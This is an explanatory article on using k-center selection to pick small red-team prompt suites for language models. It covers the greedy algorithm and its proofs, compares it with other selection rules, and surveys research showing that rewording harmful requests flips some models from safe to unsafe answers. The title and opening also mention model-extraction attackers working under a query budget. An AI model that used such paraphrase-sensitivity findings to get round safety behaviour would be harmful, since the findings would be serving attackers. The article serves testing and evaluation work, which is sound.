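# K-center selection of red-team prompts and its use by attackers

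## How k-center selection picks a small set of prompts

Red-teaming a language model means sending it prompts meant to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour, so that its developer can find the failures before someone else does. A tester can soon gather hundreds of thousands of candidate prompts from user logs and older test sets, or by having another model write them. Testing the prompts costs more than collecting them, because the model has to answer each one, a person or a second model has to judge the answer, and the work has to be repeated for every new version. A tester with 300,000 candidates may have only enough money to test 300, and must then decide which 300 to send.

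K-center selection is a method for making that choice. It picks k items from a large set, the pool, so that every item in the pool is close to at least one of the picks. The method comes from the study of where to put facilities such as fire stations. Sener and Savarese (2017) brought it into deep learning in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used it for active learning, which means choosing which unlabelled examples to have labelled so that a model learns from fewer labels. Researchers have since applied it to prompts, and in 2025 to building a test set of model behaviours. The tester's 300 chosen prompts form a red-team prompt suite. The tester wants the suite to have behaviour coverage, which means bringing out as large a share as possible of the distinct kinds of thing the model does, including failures.

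Attackers work under a similar limit. In model extraction, an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers to queries, and the query budget is the number of prompts the attacker can send. A method that gets more out of each prompt could help red-teamers or attackers.

Ordinary capability testing has the same problem. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, gathered 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks to run on 18 models, a total of 1,106,964 model-prompt pairs. They then compared methods, including k-center, for choosing 70 to 200 prompts that could stand in for the whole collection.

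### Turning prompts into points

K-center selection needs a measure of how similar two prompts are. This measure usually comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images. A neural network computes the embeddings and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The numbers serve as coordinates, so each prompt is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the distance between two points measures how different the prompts are.

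K-center selection can use many different embeddings. Yao and colleagues combined each prompt with its reference answer, or with the tests and constraints used for marking, and embedded the combined text with a general-purpose model. Sener and Savarese, who worked with images, used the activations in the last fully connected layer of the network they were training. The choice of embedding matters a great deal because k-center selection uses only the distances between embeddings. The same request in English and in Welsh may be close together in one embedding and far apart in another, where k-center selection is more likely to pick both versions.

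The theory requires the distance to be a metric. Mount (2025), in *k-Center Clustering and Gonzalez's Algorithm*, lists the conditions: distances are never negative, only identical points are at distance zero, the distance from p to q equals the distance from q to p, and the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to any third point. The main proof below depends on the last condition, called the triangle inequality.

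Text embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. One minus the cosine, the obvious distance to derive from it, breaks the triangle inequality. For example, with three directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance between neighboring directions is 0.29, but the distance from the first to the last is 1, more than the two smaller distances combined. Scaling every list to length one and measuring straight-line distance fixes this, so the proof holds. Both distances rank all pairs in the same order, so the greedy method described next makes the same picks with either one.

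### The objective and the greedy method

Write P for the pool, C for a selection of k items from it, and δ(p, c) for the distance between two items. The selected items are the centers. The covering radius of a selection is

$$\Delta(C) = \max_{p \in P} \, \min_{c \in C} \, \delta(p, c).$$

The covering radius is the largest distance from a pool item to its nearest center. K-center selection chooses k centers from the pool to make this radius as small as possible. Equivalently, it finds the smallest radius at which k balls of that radius, each centered on a pool item, cover the whole pool.

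Trying every selection is hopeless. There are more than 10^1000 ways to choose 300 prompts from 300,000. The problem is also NP-hard, and nobody knows an exact algorithm for such problems whose worst-case running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. In practice people use a fast approximation, greedy k-center:

1. Pick any item as the first center, and record every item's distance to it.
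2. Find the item whose recorded distance is largest, and make it the next center.
3. Measure every item's distance to the new center. Where this is smaller than the recorded distance, overwrite the record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k centers. The largest distance still on record is the covering radius.

Suppose the pool has eight prompts and the embedding has a single dimension, so that the prompts sit on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 20. The budget is three. Greedy starts from 0, and the recorded distances develop like this:

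| Prompt at | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| After adding 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| After adding 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The largest number in the first row belongs to the prompt at 20, so that prompt becomes the second center. The largest in the next row belongs to the prompt at 10, which becomes the third. The largest in the final row is 4, for the prompt at 4, so the covering radius is 4.

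The best possible selection is 2, 10 and 20, with a radius of 2. Any selection without 20 leaves that prompt at least 9 from the nearest center, and any selection with neither 10 nor 11 leaves one of them at least 7 away. That leaves one center for the five prompts from 0 to 4, and the best place for it is the middle one. Greedy also picked one prompt from each of the three groups, but its pick from the largest group was at the edge.

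It did so only because it started there. Starting from 2, greedy picks 20 and then 11, and reaches the optimal radius of 2. Starting from 3, it ends with a radius of 3. The starting item does not affect the worst-case guarantee, but a tester can run the method from several starts and keep the selection with the smallest radius.

Each new center requires measuring its distance to every prompt in the pool, so selecting k centers from n prompts takes about n times k measurements. With 300,000 prompts and 300 centers, that is 90 million. A table of all pairwise distances would need about 45 billion.

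K-center selection can also extend an existing set of prompts. Sener and Savarese do this with images, using the ones that already have labels as the initial centers. The greedy algorithm then adds the images farthest from them. A tester with 200 prompts from last year can start with those in the same way and spend new money only on what they leave uncovered.

### Why greedy is at most a factor of two from the best

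In the example, the greedy algorithm's radius is exactly twice the best possible radius. It is at most twice the best possible radius for any pool. The argument for this bound follows Mount.

Let r be the covering radius that greedy ends with, and let q be a pool item at distance r from its nearest center. Then any two of the k + 1 items consisting of q and the k centers are at least r apart. This holds for q and any center because q's nearest center is at distance r. For any two centers, greedy chose the later one because it was the farthest pool item from the existing centers, so it was at least as far from them as q was. At that point q was at least r from them, because adding centers can only reduce an item's distance to its nearest center.

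Now take any other selection of k centers, the best one included, and call its covering radius R. It has k centers for k + 1 items, so two of the items, g and g′, must share a nearest center c. Both lie within R of c. By the triangle inequality,

$$r \le \delta(g, g') \le \delta(g, c) + \delta(c, g') \le 2R.$$

So greedy's radius is at most twice the radius of any rival selection. In the eight-prompt pool the k + 1 items are 0, 10, 20 and the leftover prompt at 4. The best selection serves both 0 and 4 from the center at 2, and the inequality becomes 4 ≤ 2 + 2. (The factor applies to a true metric. For someone who insists on reading the result as one minus the cosine, which goes with the square of the straight-line distance, the factor of two turns into a factor of four.)

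Nobody can compute the best radius for a large pool directly, but the proof shows that it lies between r/2 and r, where r is the radius from one greedy run. Sener and Savarese used these bounds to look for a better selection than greedy's. They searched the interval by bisection, using an integer-programming solver at each step to check whether a given radius was achievable. To choose 5,000 images from a dataset of 50,000 with 10,000 already labelled, greedy took 2 seconds and the solver about 244, on top of 104 seconds for computing the distances. The solver's running time has no polynomial bound in the worst case.

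The greedy method is credited to Gonzalez (1985), *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*, although a heuristic for travelling-salesman tours had already used the farthest-first ordering. Gonzalez had a slightly different goal, which was to divide a set into k clusters so that the largest distance between two members of the same cluster was small (the title's "intercluster" is misleading). The same k + 1 items give a lower bound for both problems. Greedy leaves every item within r of its center, so two members of a cluster are at most 2r apart. Any division into k clusters must put two of the k + 1 items together, and those are at least r apart, so greedy is within a factor of two of the best division. The same factor holds for the covering radius, where greedy achieves r and no set of k centers can achieve less than r/2. Gonzalez also proved that no polynomial-time method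 can guarantee a factor below two for his version unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time solution.

Hochbaum and Shmoys (1985), in *A Best Possible Heuristic for the k-Center Problem*, proved the matching result for the covering radius. They gave an algorithm that comes within a factor of two of the smallest possible radius and showed that guaranteeing any smaller factor in polynomial time would imply P = NP. Later papers sometimes wrongly credit them with the farthest-first method as well. Their algorithm works on a graph whose edges carry the distances, and its running time grows slightly faster than the number of edges. An edge for every pair of prompts requires the 45 billion pairwise distances again, so Gonzalez's faster method is the natural choice for large pools.

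A third paper of the same year, Dyer and Frieze's *A simple heuristic for the p-centre problem* (1985), covers items that differ in importance. Each item has a weight that multiplies its distance, and the guaranteed factor becomes the smaller of 3 and 1 + α, where α is the largest weight divided by the smallest. If all weights are equal, the factor is again two. A tester who gives prompts about severe harms twice the weight of other prompts would have a guaranteed factor of three.

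### How other selection rules choose

The simplest alternative is to draw the 300 prompts at random. If one prompt in a thousand belongs to some rare kind, a random draw of 300 misses that kind about 74% of the time. K-center will pick one of the rare prompts if they are far enough from everything else in the embedding. But random sampling, unlike k-center, keeps the proportions of the pool. That matters for estimating a failure rate, the share of prompts in a stated population on which the model behaves badly. If the model fails only on the prompt at 20, the true failure rate over the eight prompts is one in eight, but the rate in the suite of 0, 10 and 20 is one in three.

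K-means, the most familiar clustering method, minimises the sum of squared distances from the items to their centers. Its centers are averages, which need not coincide with any real prompt, so a tester takes the prompt nearest to each average. Its relative k-median minimises the plain sum of distances. Facility location, the rule that Yao and colleagues favour, is close to k-median but works with similarities. With w for the similarity between two items and A for the selected set, it maximises

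$$f(A) = \sum_{i \in P} \max_{j \in A} w_{ij}.$$

Like k-center, the rule scores each prompt in the pool by its similarity to the closest selected prompt. It then sums these scores, whereas k-center uses only the worst one. In a pool of 300,000, a single prompt far from the rest barely changes the sum but can determine k-center's covering radius.

With three picks and three well-separated groups, these rules mostly agree on the eight-prompt pool. Cut the budget to two and they part:

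| Rule | What it optimises | Prompts chosen | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-center, exact | smallest worst distance | 4 and 20 | 7 |
| K-means, nearest prompts | smallest sum of squared distances | 2 and 11 | 9 |
| Facility location (similarity = 20 minus distance) | largest total similarity | 2 and 11 | 9 |
| Largest smallest gap | widest spacing between picks | 0 and 20 | 10 |
| Greedy k-center from 0 | approximates the top row | 0 and 20 | 10 |

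K-means and facility location put one center in the middle of the main cluster and another next to the pair at 10 and 11, which leaves the isolated prompt at 20 far from both centers. Exact k-center uses one of its two picks on that prompt. The last row shows that a factor of two is a weak guarantee on a small pool, since the nearest-prompt version of k-means covers the pool better here than greedy k-center does, even by k-center's own measure.

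An outlier is worth picking if it is a kind of request that nobody thought to test, but not if it is a line of corrupted text. Sener and Savarese consider k-center's sensitivity to outliers a weakness, and they let their solver leave up to one unlabelled image in ten thousand uncovered. Facility location has the opposite problem. Yao and colleagues found that one well-placed prompt has some similarity to most of the pool, so the first few picks collect nearly all the available total and later picks add almost nothing. To correct this, they keep only the largest similarities for each prompt and set the rest to zero. Facility location also has a greedy method, which adds the item with the largest gain each time and reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total.

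The rule in the fourth row is to choose k items so that the two closest of them are as far apart as possible. This differs from coverage because it ignores how far the unselected items are from the selected ones. Operations researchers call it max-min dispersion, and Ravi and colleagues (1994), in *Heuristic and Special Case Algorithms for Dispersion Problems*, treat it as a problem of keeping facilities away from one another. Greedy k-center is also a good method for this goal, because the item farthest from its nearest center is both the least covered item and the candidate that keeps the selected items most widely spaced.

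Greedy's smallest gap between picks is again within a factor of two of the best possible, a guarantee that Mahabadi and Trajanovski (2023), in *Core-sets for Fair and Diverse Data Summarization*, list among the algorithm's well-known properties. Let s be the smallest gap between greedy's k centers. When greedy added the last center, every item in the pool lay within s of one of the k − 1 earlier centers. Among any k items, two must therefore lie within s of the same earlier center and at most 2s apart, so no selection of k items has a smallest gap above 2s. For three picks from the eight prompts, greedy's 0, 10 and 20 have a smallest gap of 10, the largest possible on a line of length 20, but twice the optimal covering radius. The selection with the best radius, 2, 10 and 20, has a smallest gap of only 8.

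### Stopping at a distance instead of a count

A tester who has no fixed k can choose a distance t and run the greedy algorithm until every item in the pool is within t of its nearest center. Any two centers in the resulting suite are more than t apart, because otherwise the run would have ended before the later one was added.

With t = 3, greedy selects the prompts at 0, 20 and 10, then adds the one at 4 because it is still 4 away from its nearest center. It stops with four centers, a radius of 2 and a smallest gap of 4. The size of the suite now depends on the variety in the pool, and greedy skips near-duplicates. A ball of radius t/2 can hold at most one of the selected prompts, so any selection that covers the pool with radius t/2 needs at least as many centers as greedy used.

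### Two meanings of "core-set"

Papers that use k-center often call the selected items a core-set, though some of them don't justify the term. In geometry, core-sets began as a way to speed up computation. *Geometric Approximation via Coresets* (Agarwal, Har-Peled and Varadarajan, 2005) describes quickly extracting a small subset, running a slow algorithm on it, and applying the answer to the full set. This is safe only if the subset's error is bounded. Mahabadi and Trajanovski call a subset an α-approximate core-set for an optimisation problem if the best value attainable within the subset is within a factor α of the best in the full set.

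In much of the literature the subset also carries weights, and the bound has to hold for every question of a given kind. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (2018) has the standard form. If L is a cost computed on the full dataset and L̂ the same cost estimated from the weighted subset, the subset is an ε-core-set when

$$\left| \frac{\hat{L}}{L} - 1 \right| \le \epsilon$$

for every setting of the parameters θ on which the cost depends. A weaker version asks for this only at the best setting. Maalouf, Jubran and Feldman (2021), in *Introduction to Coresets*, work through the simplest case, the mean of a set of points, and the eight prompts show what the weights do there. The mean position is 6.375. The plain average of 2, 10 and 20 is 10.67, which is badly off. Weight the three by the number of prompts each one serves (five, two and one) and the average is 6.25.

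Unweighted k-center selection satisfies a bound of this general type, for covering and with an additive error. If every selected item is within distance D of some point in a set, then by the triangle inequality every item in the pool is within D plus the covering radius of some point in that set. This bound implies nothing about averages, such as a failure rate.

Active learning uses the word "core-set" more loosely. Sener and Savarese define core-set selection as choosing points such that a model trained on them is competitive on the rest of the data. They arrive at k-center because their bound on the loss shrinks with the covering radius. Yao and colleagues define a benchmark core-set as a small set of prompts whose scores approximate the scores on the full collection. They measure how good the approximation is on models held out from tuning, but do not prove an error bound on the scores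 in advance. Feldman complained of "many inconsistent coreset definitions" in the 2020 survey *Introduction to Core-sets*, before the term was used for language-model benchmarks.

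## What the covering guarantee proves about a tested model

The theoretical case for k-center selection in deep learning is a bound that shrinks with the covering radius and applies to a model trained on the selected items. A red-teamer instead has a finished model and wants to know how badly it can behave on the rest of the pool if it behaves well on the selected prompts. A similar argument answers that question, but it requires an assumption about the model that experiments on prompt wording often contradict.

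### The theorem about training

Sener and Savarese consider a pool of n images. Someone labels a subset S and trains a classifier on it, and a loss function measures how wrong the classifier is on each image. Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which, with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \ell(x_j, y_j) \right| \le r\,(\lambda_\ell + \lambda_\eta B m) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

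| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ℓ(x, y) | loss of the trained classifier on image x when the true label is y |
| r | covering radius of S |
| λ_ℓ | the most the loss can change per unit of distance, for a fixed label |
| λ_η | the most the probability of any one label can change per unit of distance |
| B | the largest possible loss |
| m | the number of classes |
| γ | the accepted chance that the inequality fails |

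The left-hand side is the gap between the classifier's average loss on the whole pool and its average loss on the images it learned from. The last term on the right quickly becomes negligible as the pool grows, and is about 0.005 with 50,000 images, B = 1 and γ = 0.05. The number of labelled images does not appear in the bound, so a new label improves the bound only if it reduces the radius.

The proof compares each unlabelled image with a labelled image at most r away, on which the loss is assumed to be zero. Between the two images, the loss can rise by up to λ_ℓ r. The probability of each of the m classes can also shift by up to λ_η r, and the loss for any class is at most B. Together these give the first term, which limits the expected loss. The left-hand side contains the actual loss, which depends on labels that are partly random. The second term accounts for this difference using Hoeffding's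 inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value.

The guarantee assumes that the images and their labels are independent draws from one distribution because its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. A collection of photographs may come close to meeting this assumption, but a red-team pool that mixes user logs, old test sets and model-written variations of the same request does not.

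The theorem also assumes a smooth loss. Sener and Savarese prove this for convolutional networks, with a constant of

$$\lambda_\ell = \frac{\sqrt{m-1}}{m}\,\alpha^{\text{layers}},$$

where α is the largest total input weight of any neuron. For ten classes, sixteen layers and α = 2, the constant is almost 20,000. They point out that α can be made small without changing the predicted labels. But shrinking the weights also flattens the network's probabilities, and that raises the training loss, which the theorem needs at zero. The proof covers a loss based on straight-line distance between probabilities, while their experiments used the more common cross-entropy loss.

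The assumption that label probabilities vary smoothly is strong where classes meet. If every image has one definite label, the probability of that label drops from one to zero between two images of different classes, so λ_η is at least one divided by the distance between them. Equilbey (2026) shows in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* that the bound is then below the largest possible loss, and therefore informative, only if the radius is smaller than the smallest distance between two classes, divided by the number of classes. On a pool of 1,297 digit images, and on 2,000 MNIST digits under eight distance measures, that threshold was smaller than the distance between any two images in the pool, so only selecting the whole pool would meet it.

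The remaining assumption is zero loss on every labelled image, which Sener and Savarese call "not an entirely realistic assumption". Equilbey shows that the proof needs a slightly stronger one. Suppose there are two classes and every label is a coin flip. A classifier that learns from one image and predicts its label everywhere has zero training loss. Neither its predictions nor the label probabilities vary with distance, so the first term of the bound is also zero. Yet the classifier is wrong on about half the pool. The proof excludes this example because it requires zero loss for every label that a selected image could have had, not just the one it received.

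Even if we grant all of this, the theorem describes a classifier trained on S. The classifier has zero loss on S because of that training, and a different S would produce a different classifier. Testing a model does not change it. *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes Sener and Savarese's bound, which applies to the loss after retraining, from its own, which applies to the loss of the current model. A tester is also evaluating the current model.

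### The version a tester needs

Let f(p) be the failure score of prompt p, a number from 0 to 1. It could be the probability that a judge marks the model's answer as harmful. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of embedding distance. If c is the center nearest to p and r is the covering radius, then

$$|f(p) - f(c)| \le L\,\delta(p, c) \le L r.$$

This proof holds for any selection rule and does not involve training, label probabilities or independent samples. K-center is the rule that minimizes the margin L × r.

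If L = 0.5 and the radius is 0.4, the margin is 0.2, so a tester who wants to rule out scores above 0.5 anywhere in the pool needs every center to score 0.3 or less. If one center scores 0.35, a prompt near it could score 0.55. The inequality also gives a lower bound: if a center scores 0.9, every prompt within 0.4 of it scores at least 0.7.

The result is sensitive to L. At L = 1 the centers have to score 0.1 or less, and above L = 1.25 even perfect scores prove nothing. L = 0.5 is a generous assumption, because it requires a prompt that always fails to be exactly opposite any prompt that never fails. Embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, and a score that changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance needs that entire distance to go from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.4 is demanding too, since it requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 between every prompt and its center.

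The inequality also assumes each center's score is known, but a tester has to estimate it from answers that vary between runs. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), classifying prompts from a single answer gets 7.6% of them wrong. To be 95% confident that one center fails no more than 30% of the time, a tester needs nine answers from it without a failure. The same confidence about 300 centers at once requires 25 answers without a failure from each, or 7,500 in all. The judge is another source of error. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that in one experiment, rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning shifted the share of answers marked as harmful. The margin therefore applies to scores from one particular judge.

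The average score over the pool has a tighter bound. If each center's score is weighted by the number of prompts nearest to it, the weighted average differs from the true average by at most L times the mean distance from a prompt to its nearest center. In the pool of eight prompts on a line, the best selection (2, 10 and 20) has a radius of 2 but a mean distance of 0.875. On the MNIST pool, Equilbey found a higher mean distance for greedy k-center than for random selection, because the greedy method picks isolated images and leaves those in crowded areas farther from a center.

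### Rare regions and random sampling

Suppose a model fails on a region that holds 0.1% of the pool, which is 300 prompts out of 300,000. A random sample of 200 prompts has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of around 3,000.

K-center can do much better if the region is isolated. When every prompt outside the region is farther from it than the covering radius, at least one center must lie inside it. This is true however rare the region is, even if it is a single prompt, and it requires no assumption about the model. But a center in the region reveals the failure only if the model fails on that prompt, so the tester still relies on the model behaving similarly across the region.

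This argument does not apply to a small failing region inside a dense one. Suppose the 300 bad prompts are scattered through a cluster of 30,000 ordinary requests, all within 0.4 of one center. K-center may pick only one prompt from that cluster, and a pick made without regard to failures has a 1% chance of being a bad prompt. Random sampling still has an 18% chance of finding one, because its chances do not depend on where the failures are. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) describes the same property in benchmark selection, where methods that aim for variety, including k-center, are designed to give dense regions less weight.

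Random sampling also gives a bound on the failure rate, which k-center cannot. If 200 random prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate over the pool is below 1.5%. This bound depends only on the random draw, so it holds whatever the embedding and however erratic the model. It cannot rule out rare failures, because nearly 4,500 prompts in a pool of 300,000 could still fail.

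A tester who cannot run enough prompts to cover the whole pool at a useful radius can cover part of it instead. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, argue that full coverage is practical only with a large labelling budget. With a small one, they fix the radius and choose the items that cover as much of the pool as possible. In testing, this would give a margin that holds for, say, 80% of the pool, and a list of the prompts left uncovered. The tester would lose the guarantee for isolated regions, which is k-center's greatest strength.

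### Whether similar prompts get similar responses

The smoothness assumption rules out the dense cluster, where 300 bad prompts sit close to a harmless center. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Axiotis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one item chosen at random has a loss of 1 and all the others have a loss of 0. No method can reliably find that item without checking a large part of the dataset. A tester who can try 300 prompts from a pool of 300,000 has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, whatever selection rule they use.

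Real models are less extreme than that, but they are not very smooth either. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 370 harmful requests in a standard form and four other forms meant to keep the meaning, then sent all of them to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests that got a safe answer in the standard form got an unsafe answer in at least one of the others. Chance does not explain these flips, because repeating the standard form five times on two of the models, with randomness set to its minimum, produced no new unsafe answers. Changes in meaning do not explain them either, because the results hardly changed when the researchers dropped the versions that their judge thought had altered the request. Harmless prompts flipped as well, and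 models refused 6% to 18% of those they had answered in the standard form when the prompts were put in another form.

These models are no longer the newest, and the flips alone do not determine L, which also depends on how far apart an embedding places the versions. If two versions are 0.2 apart (a cosine similarity of 0.98) and the score goes from 0 to 1 between them, L is at least 5. With a radius of 0.4, the margin is then at least 2, which is larger than the score's entire range of 0 to 1.

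Earlier work on smaller and older models had similar results. In *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025) found that a prompt with a harmless answer sometimes has a close neighbour with a harmful answer.

By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested paraphrases of dilemmas such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Across 262 prompts and four models, paraphrases that had passed a check for meaning produced no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the subject first. This is compatible with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who also saw average rates move little from one form to the next, because some requests became unsafe while others became safe. A stable average is useful for estimating a failure rate, but the covering bound applies to every prompt, so individual flips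 matter even when they cancel out in the average.

Embedding distance may be part of the problem. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested how well it predicts a change in a model's output. They took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot, made 50 variants of each by changing one word, and compared the distance between two variants with the change in the model's probabilities for the next token (the next word or piece of a word). The rank correlation, which is 1 when distance ranks the changes perfectly and 0 when it doesn't help rank them, was 0.21 for the small model Qwen3-0.6B and 0.15 for GPT-2. A distance computed from the model's derivatives reached 0.84 and 0.91, respectively.

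The low figures are partly due to the set-up. The researchers used the raw embeddings of individual tokens, whereas a tester would embed the whole prompt. One-word variants are also all nearly the same distance apart, so distance barely distinguishes them. The high figures are of limited use for selection because computing the better distance takes several passes through the model for each pair of prompts, while running a prompt to see the next-token probabilities takes one.

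In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) derive an approximate bound of the same kind as the tester's. It limits the change in the log probability of an answer to the local steepness of the model times the distance between its internal representations of the two prompts. In an image classifier, pictures of the same class tend to move closer together through most of the layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance near zero in the early layers to about 70 at the end, and the bound grew with the distance. A large bound cannot rule out a change in the answer, even when the distance is measured inside the model itself, but it does not prove that the answer changes.

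The best evidence for smoothness is statistical. Axiotis and colleagues grouped translation examples using embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and measured the loss of a much larger model, T5, on each example. On average, an example's loss was much closer to that of its cluster's center than to that of a random example, so a small model's embeddings can carry information about a larger model's behaviour. On MNIST, they also measured how fast the loss changes by dividing the difference in loss by the squared distance to the center. This ratio was 0.0066 at the 60th percentile and 0.059 at the 99th, about nine times higher. A bound on averages can remain useful when a few ratios are high, but the covering bound has to use the highest ratio in the pool.

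A tester could estimate L by scoring pairs of nearby prompts and recording the largest ratio of score difference to distance. This gives only a lower bound on L, because a pair outside the sample may have a larger ratio. The margin L × r is therefore a working estimate rather than a guarantee.

### The cost of a smaller radius

If L is large, a tester can reduce the margin by shrinking the radius, but the number of centers this takes depends on the dimension. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2^d, so covering the same space takes roughly 2^d times as many balls. In 10 dimensions, that is a factor of 1,024. A tester with 300 centers would need about 307,000 to halve the margin, more than the whole pool of 300,000. Doubling the budget to 600 would shrink the radius by only about 7%, reducing a margin of 0.2 to about 0.187.

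The relevant dimension is the effective one, the number of directions in which the data varies. It is far lower than the length of the embedding, but ten is still an optimistic figure. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated it for 10,000 Wikipedia texts under five embedding models that take an instruction along with the text. The estimates ranged from 11 to 26 with instructions meant for clustering, and from 32 to 81 with instructions meant for search or for judging similarity. At 20 dimensions, halving the radius multiplies the number of centers by about a million.

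Concentrating on one small area does not necessarily help. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) includes estimates of the effective dimension of thousands of machine-written variations on a single medical text. In an embedding of 768 numbers, the estimates for one model's variations ranged from 4 to 32, depending on how much randomness the model was allowed.

These multiples assume a pool that fills its space evenly. Real pools are finite and clumped, and no selection needs more centers than there are prompts. For a binary outcome, the covering argument works only if the radius is smaller than the closest distance between two items with different outcomes. In Equilbey's measurements, greedy k-center had to select 54% of the digits pool to reach that radius, and 88% to 93% of the MNIST pool, depending on the distance. A tester whose model either refuses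 or complies faces the same requirement, but can't know the distance between the closest refusal and compliance before running the prompts.

### Prompts outside the pool and differences the embedding misses

The margin applies only to prompts in the pool. For a new prompt, the tester can measure its distance d to the nearest center and conclude that its score is at most the center's score plus L × d. This bound is useful only if the prompt resembles something in the suite. Adding more prompts to the pool extends the margin to them, but if the centers stay fixed, the radius either stays the same or grows.

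A tester can check how well the pool represents ordinary use. If 1,000 fresh prompts drawn at random from user traffic all lie within the radius of some center, then with 95% confidence no more than about 0.3% of that traffic lies outside. This bound doesn't apply to prompts from people who deliberately write unusual ones, and much red-teaming is done because of such people.

The covering guarantee applies only to differences between prompts that the embedding captures. General-purpose embeddings capture topic very well. In *HumT DumT* (2025), researchers clustered real chatbot prompts by a standard sentence embedding and gave the groups names such as coding, politics, life advice and mathematics. But a model's behaviour can also vary within a topic. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that the topic of a prompt is separable from the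 reason a model gives for refusing it, because prompts rewritten on the same topic could be used to steer a model towards a different kind of refusal. A suite with a small radius in an embedding that mainly captures topic may therefore contain a prompt on every subject and still miss a kind of failure that occurs across subjects.

Yao and colleagues found text embeddings a sound basis for picking prompts whose scores approximate those of a full benchmark. An average can still be approximately right when many pairs of neighbouring prompts have different results, because the errors partly cancel. But a single such pair can break a limit on the worst prompt in the pool.

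## Experiments on choosing training examples

Most experiments with k-center selection measure how well a network learns from the selected examples. The method clearly outperformed the alternatives in 2018, but several later groups could not reproduce the result. Their experiments still matter to testers because they show what k-center selects when it can pick only a few examples, and how much the results depend on the embedding.

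### The 2018 image experiments

In a 2018 conference paper, Sener and Savarese tested k-center selection on three image-classification tasks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has the same number in 100 classes, and SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers. They labelled a small random set of images, trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on it, and measured distances between images in the network's last fully connected layer. They then used k-center to choose the next batch to label and retrained the network from scratch. They averaged the accuracy over five random starting sets.

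Sener and Savarese compared k-center selection with random selection, k-median clustering and several methods that pick the images a network is least sure about. K-center beat all of them on every task. Random selection beat the uncertainty methods, even one that used the true labels to favour images with a high loss. They think this happened because the uncertain images in a batch resembled one another and left large parts of the pool unsampled.

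K-center's lead grew when the network also learned from the unlabelled images. Sener and Savarese credit the better features, which give more accurate distances, but the training method changed too, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The lead shrank on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the larger number of classes, which increases the bound in their theorem, but that bound is too loose on real image pools to explain much. The number of labels per class may matter more. With 5,000 labels, CIFAR-10 has 500 per class but CIFAR-100 has only 50, and k-center did badly in later experiments when labels were scarce.

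### Leaving outliers uncovered

These results come from robust k-center, the version whose integer-programming solver may leave 0.01% of the unlabelled images uncovered, or four in 40,000.

For the eight prompts on a line, exact k-center with two picks had a radius of 7. With one exception allowed, the picks are the prompts at 2 and either 10 or 11. The radius drops to 2, but the prompt at 20 goes untested.

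In a pool of 300,000 prompts, the same allowance is 30 prompts. Robust k-center can therefore skip an isolated region of up to 30 prompts that ordinary k-center would have to sample. Skipping four strange images has almost no effect on training a classifier, but skipping these prompts may remove a tester's only examples of a failure. A tester who uses the allowance should read the skipped prompts, since reading 30 takes a few minutes.

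On CIFAR-100, the solver's selections led to slightly higher accuracy than the greedy method's, a gain that Sener and Savarese call "small but important". Only the solver could skip outliers, so the gain may have come from skipping them rather than from a smaller radius. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) cites earlier tests in which greedy k-center did better than the exact version. Greedy k-center still beat the other baselines in Sener and Savarese's 2018 experiments, and most later comparisons use it.

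### Attempts to repeat the result

Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, compared greedy k-center and other active-learning methods with random selection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran each method 25 times, training five networks from each of five starting sets. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and no method differed significantly from random selection.

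They also collected published figures for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the images labelled:

| Selection method | Who ran it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| K-center | Sener and Savarese | about 55% |
| Random | Sener and Savarese | 48% |
| K-center | another group, in 2019 | 47.0% |
| Random | Munjal and colleagues | 48.4% |
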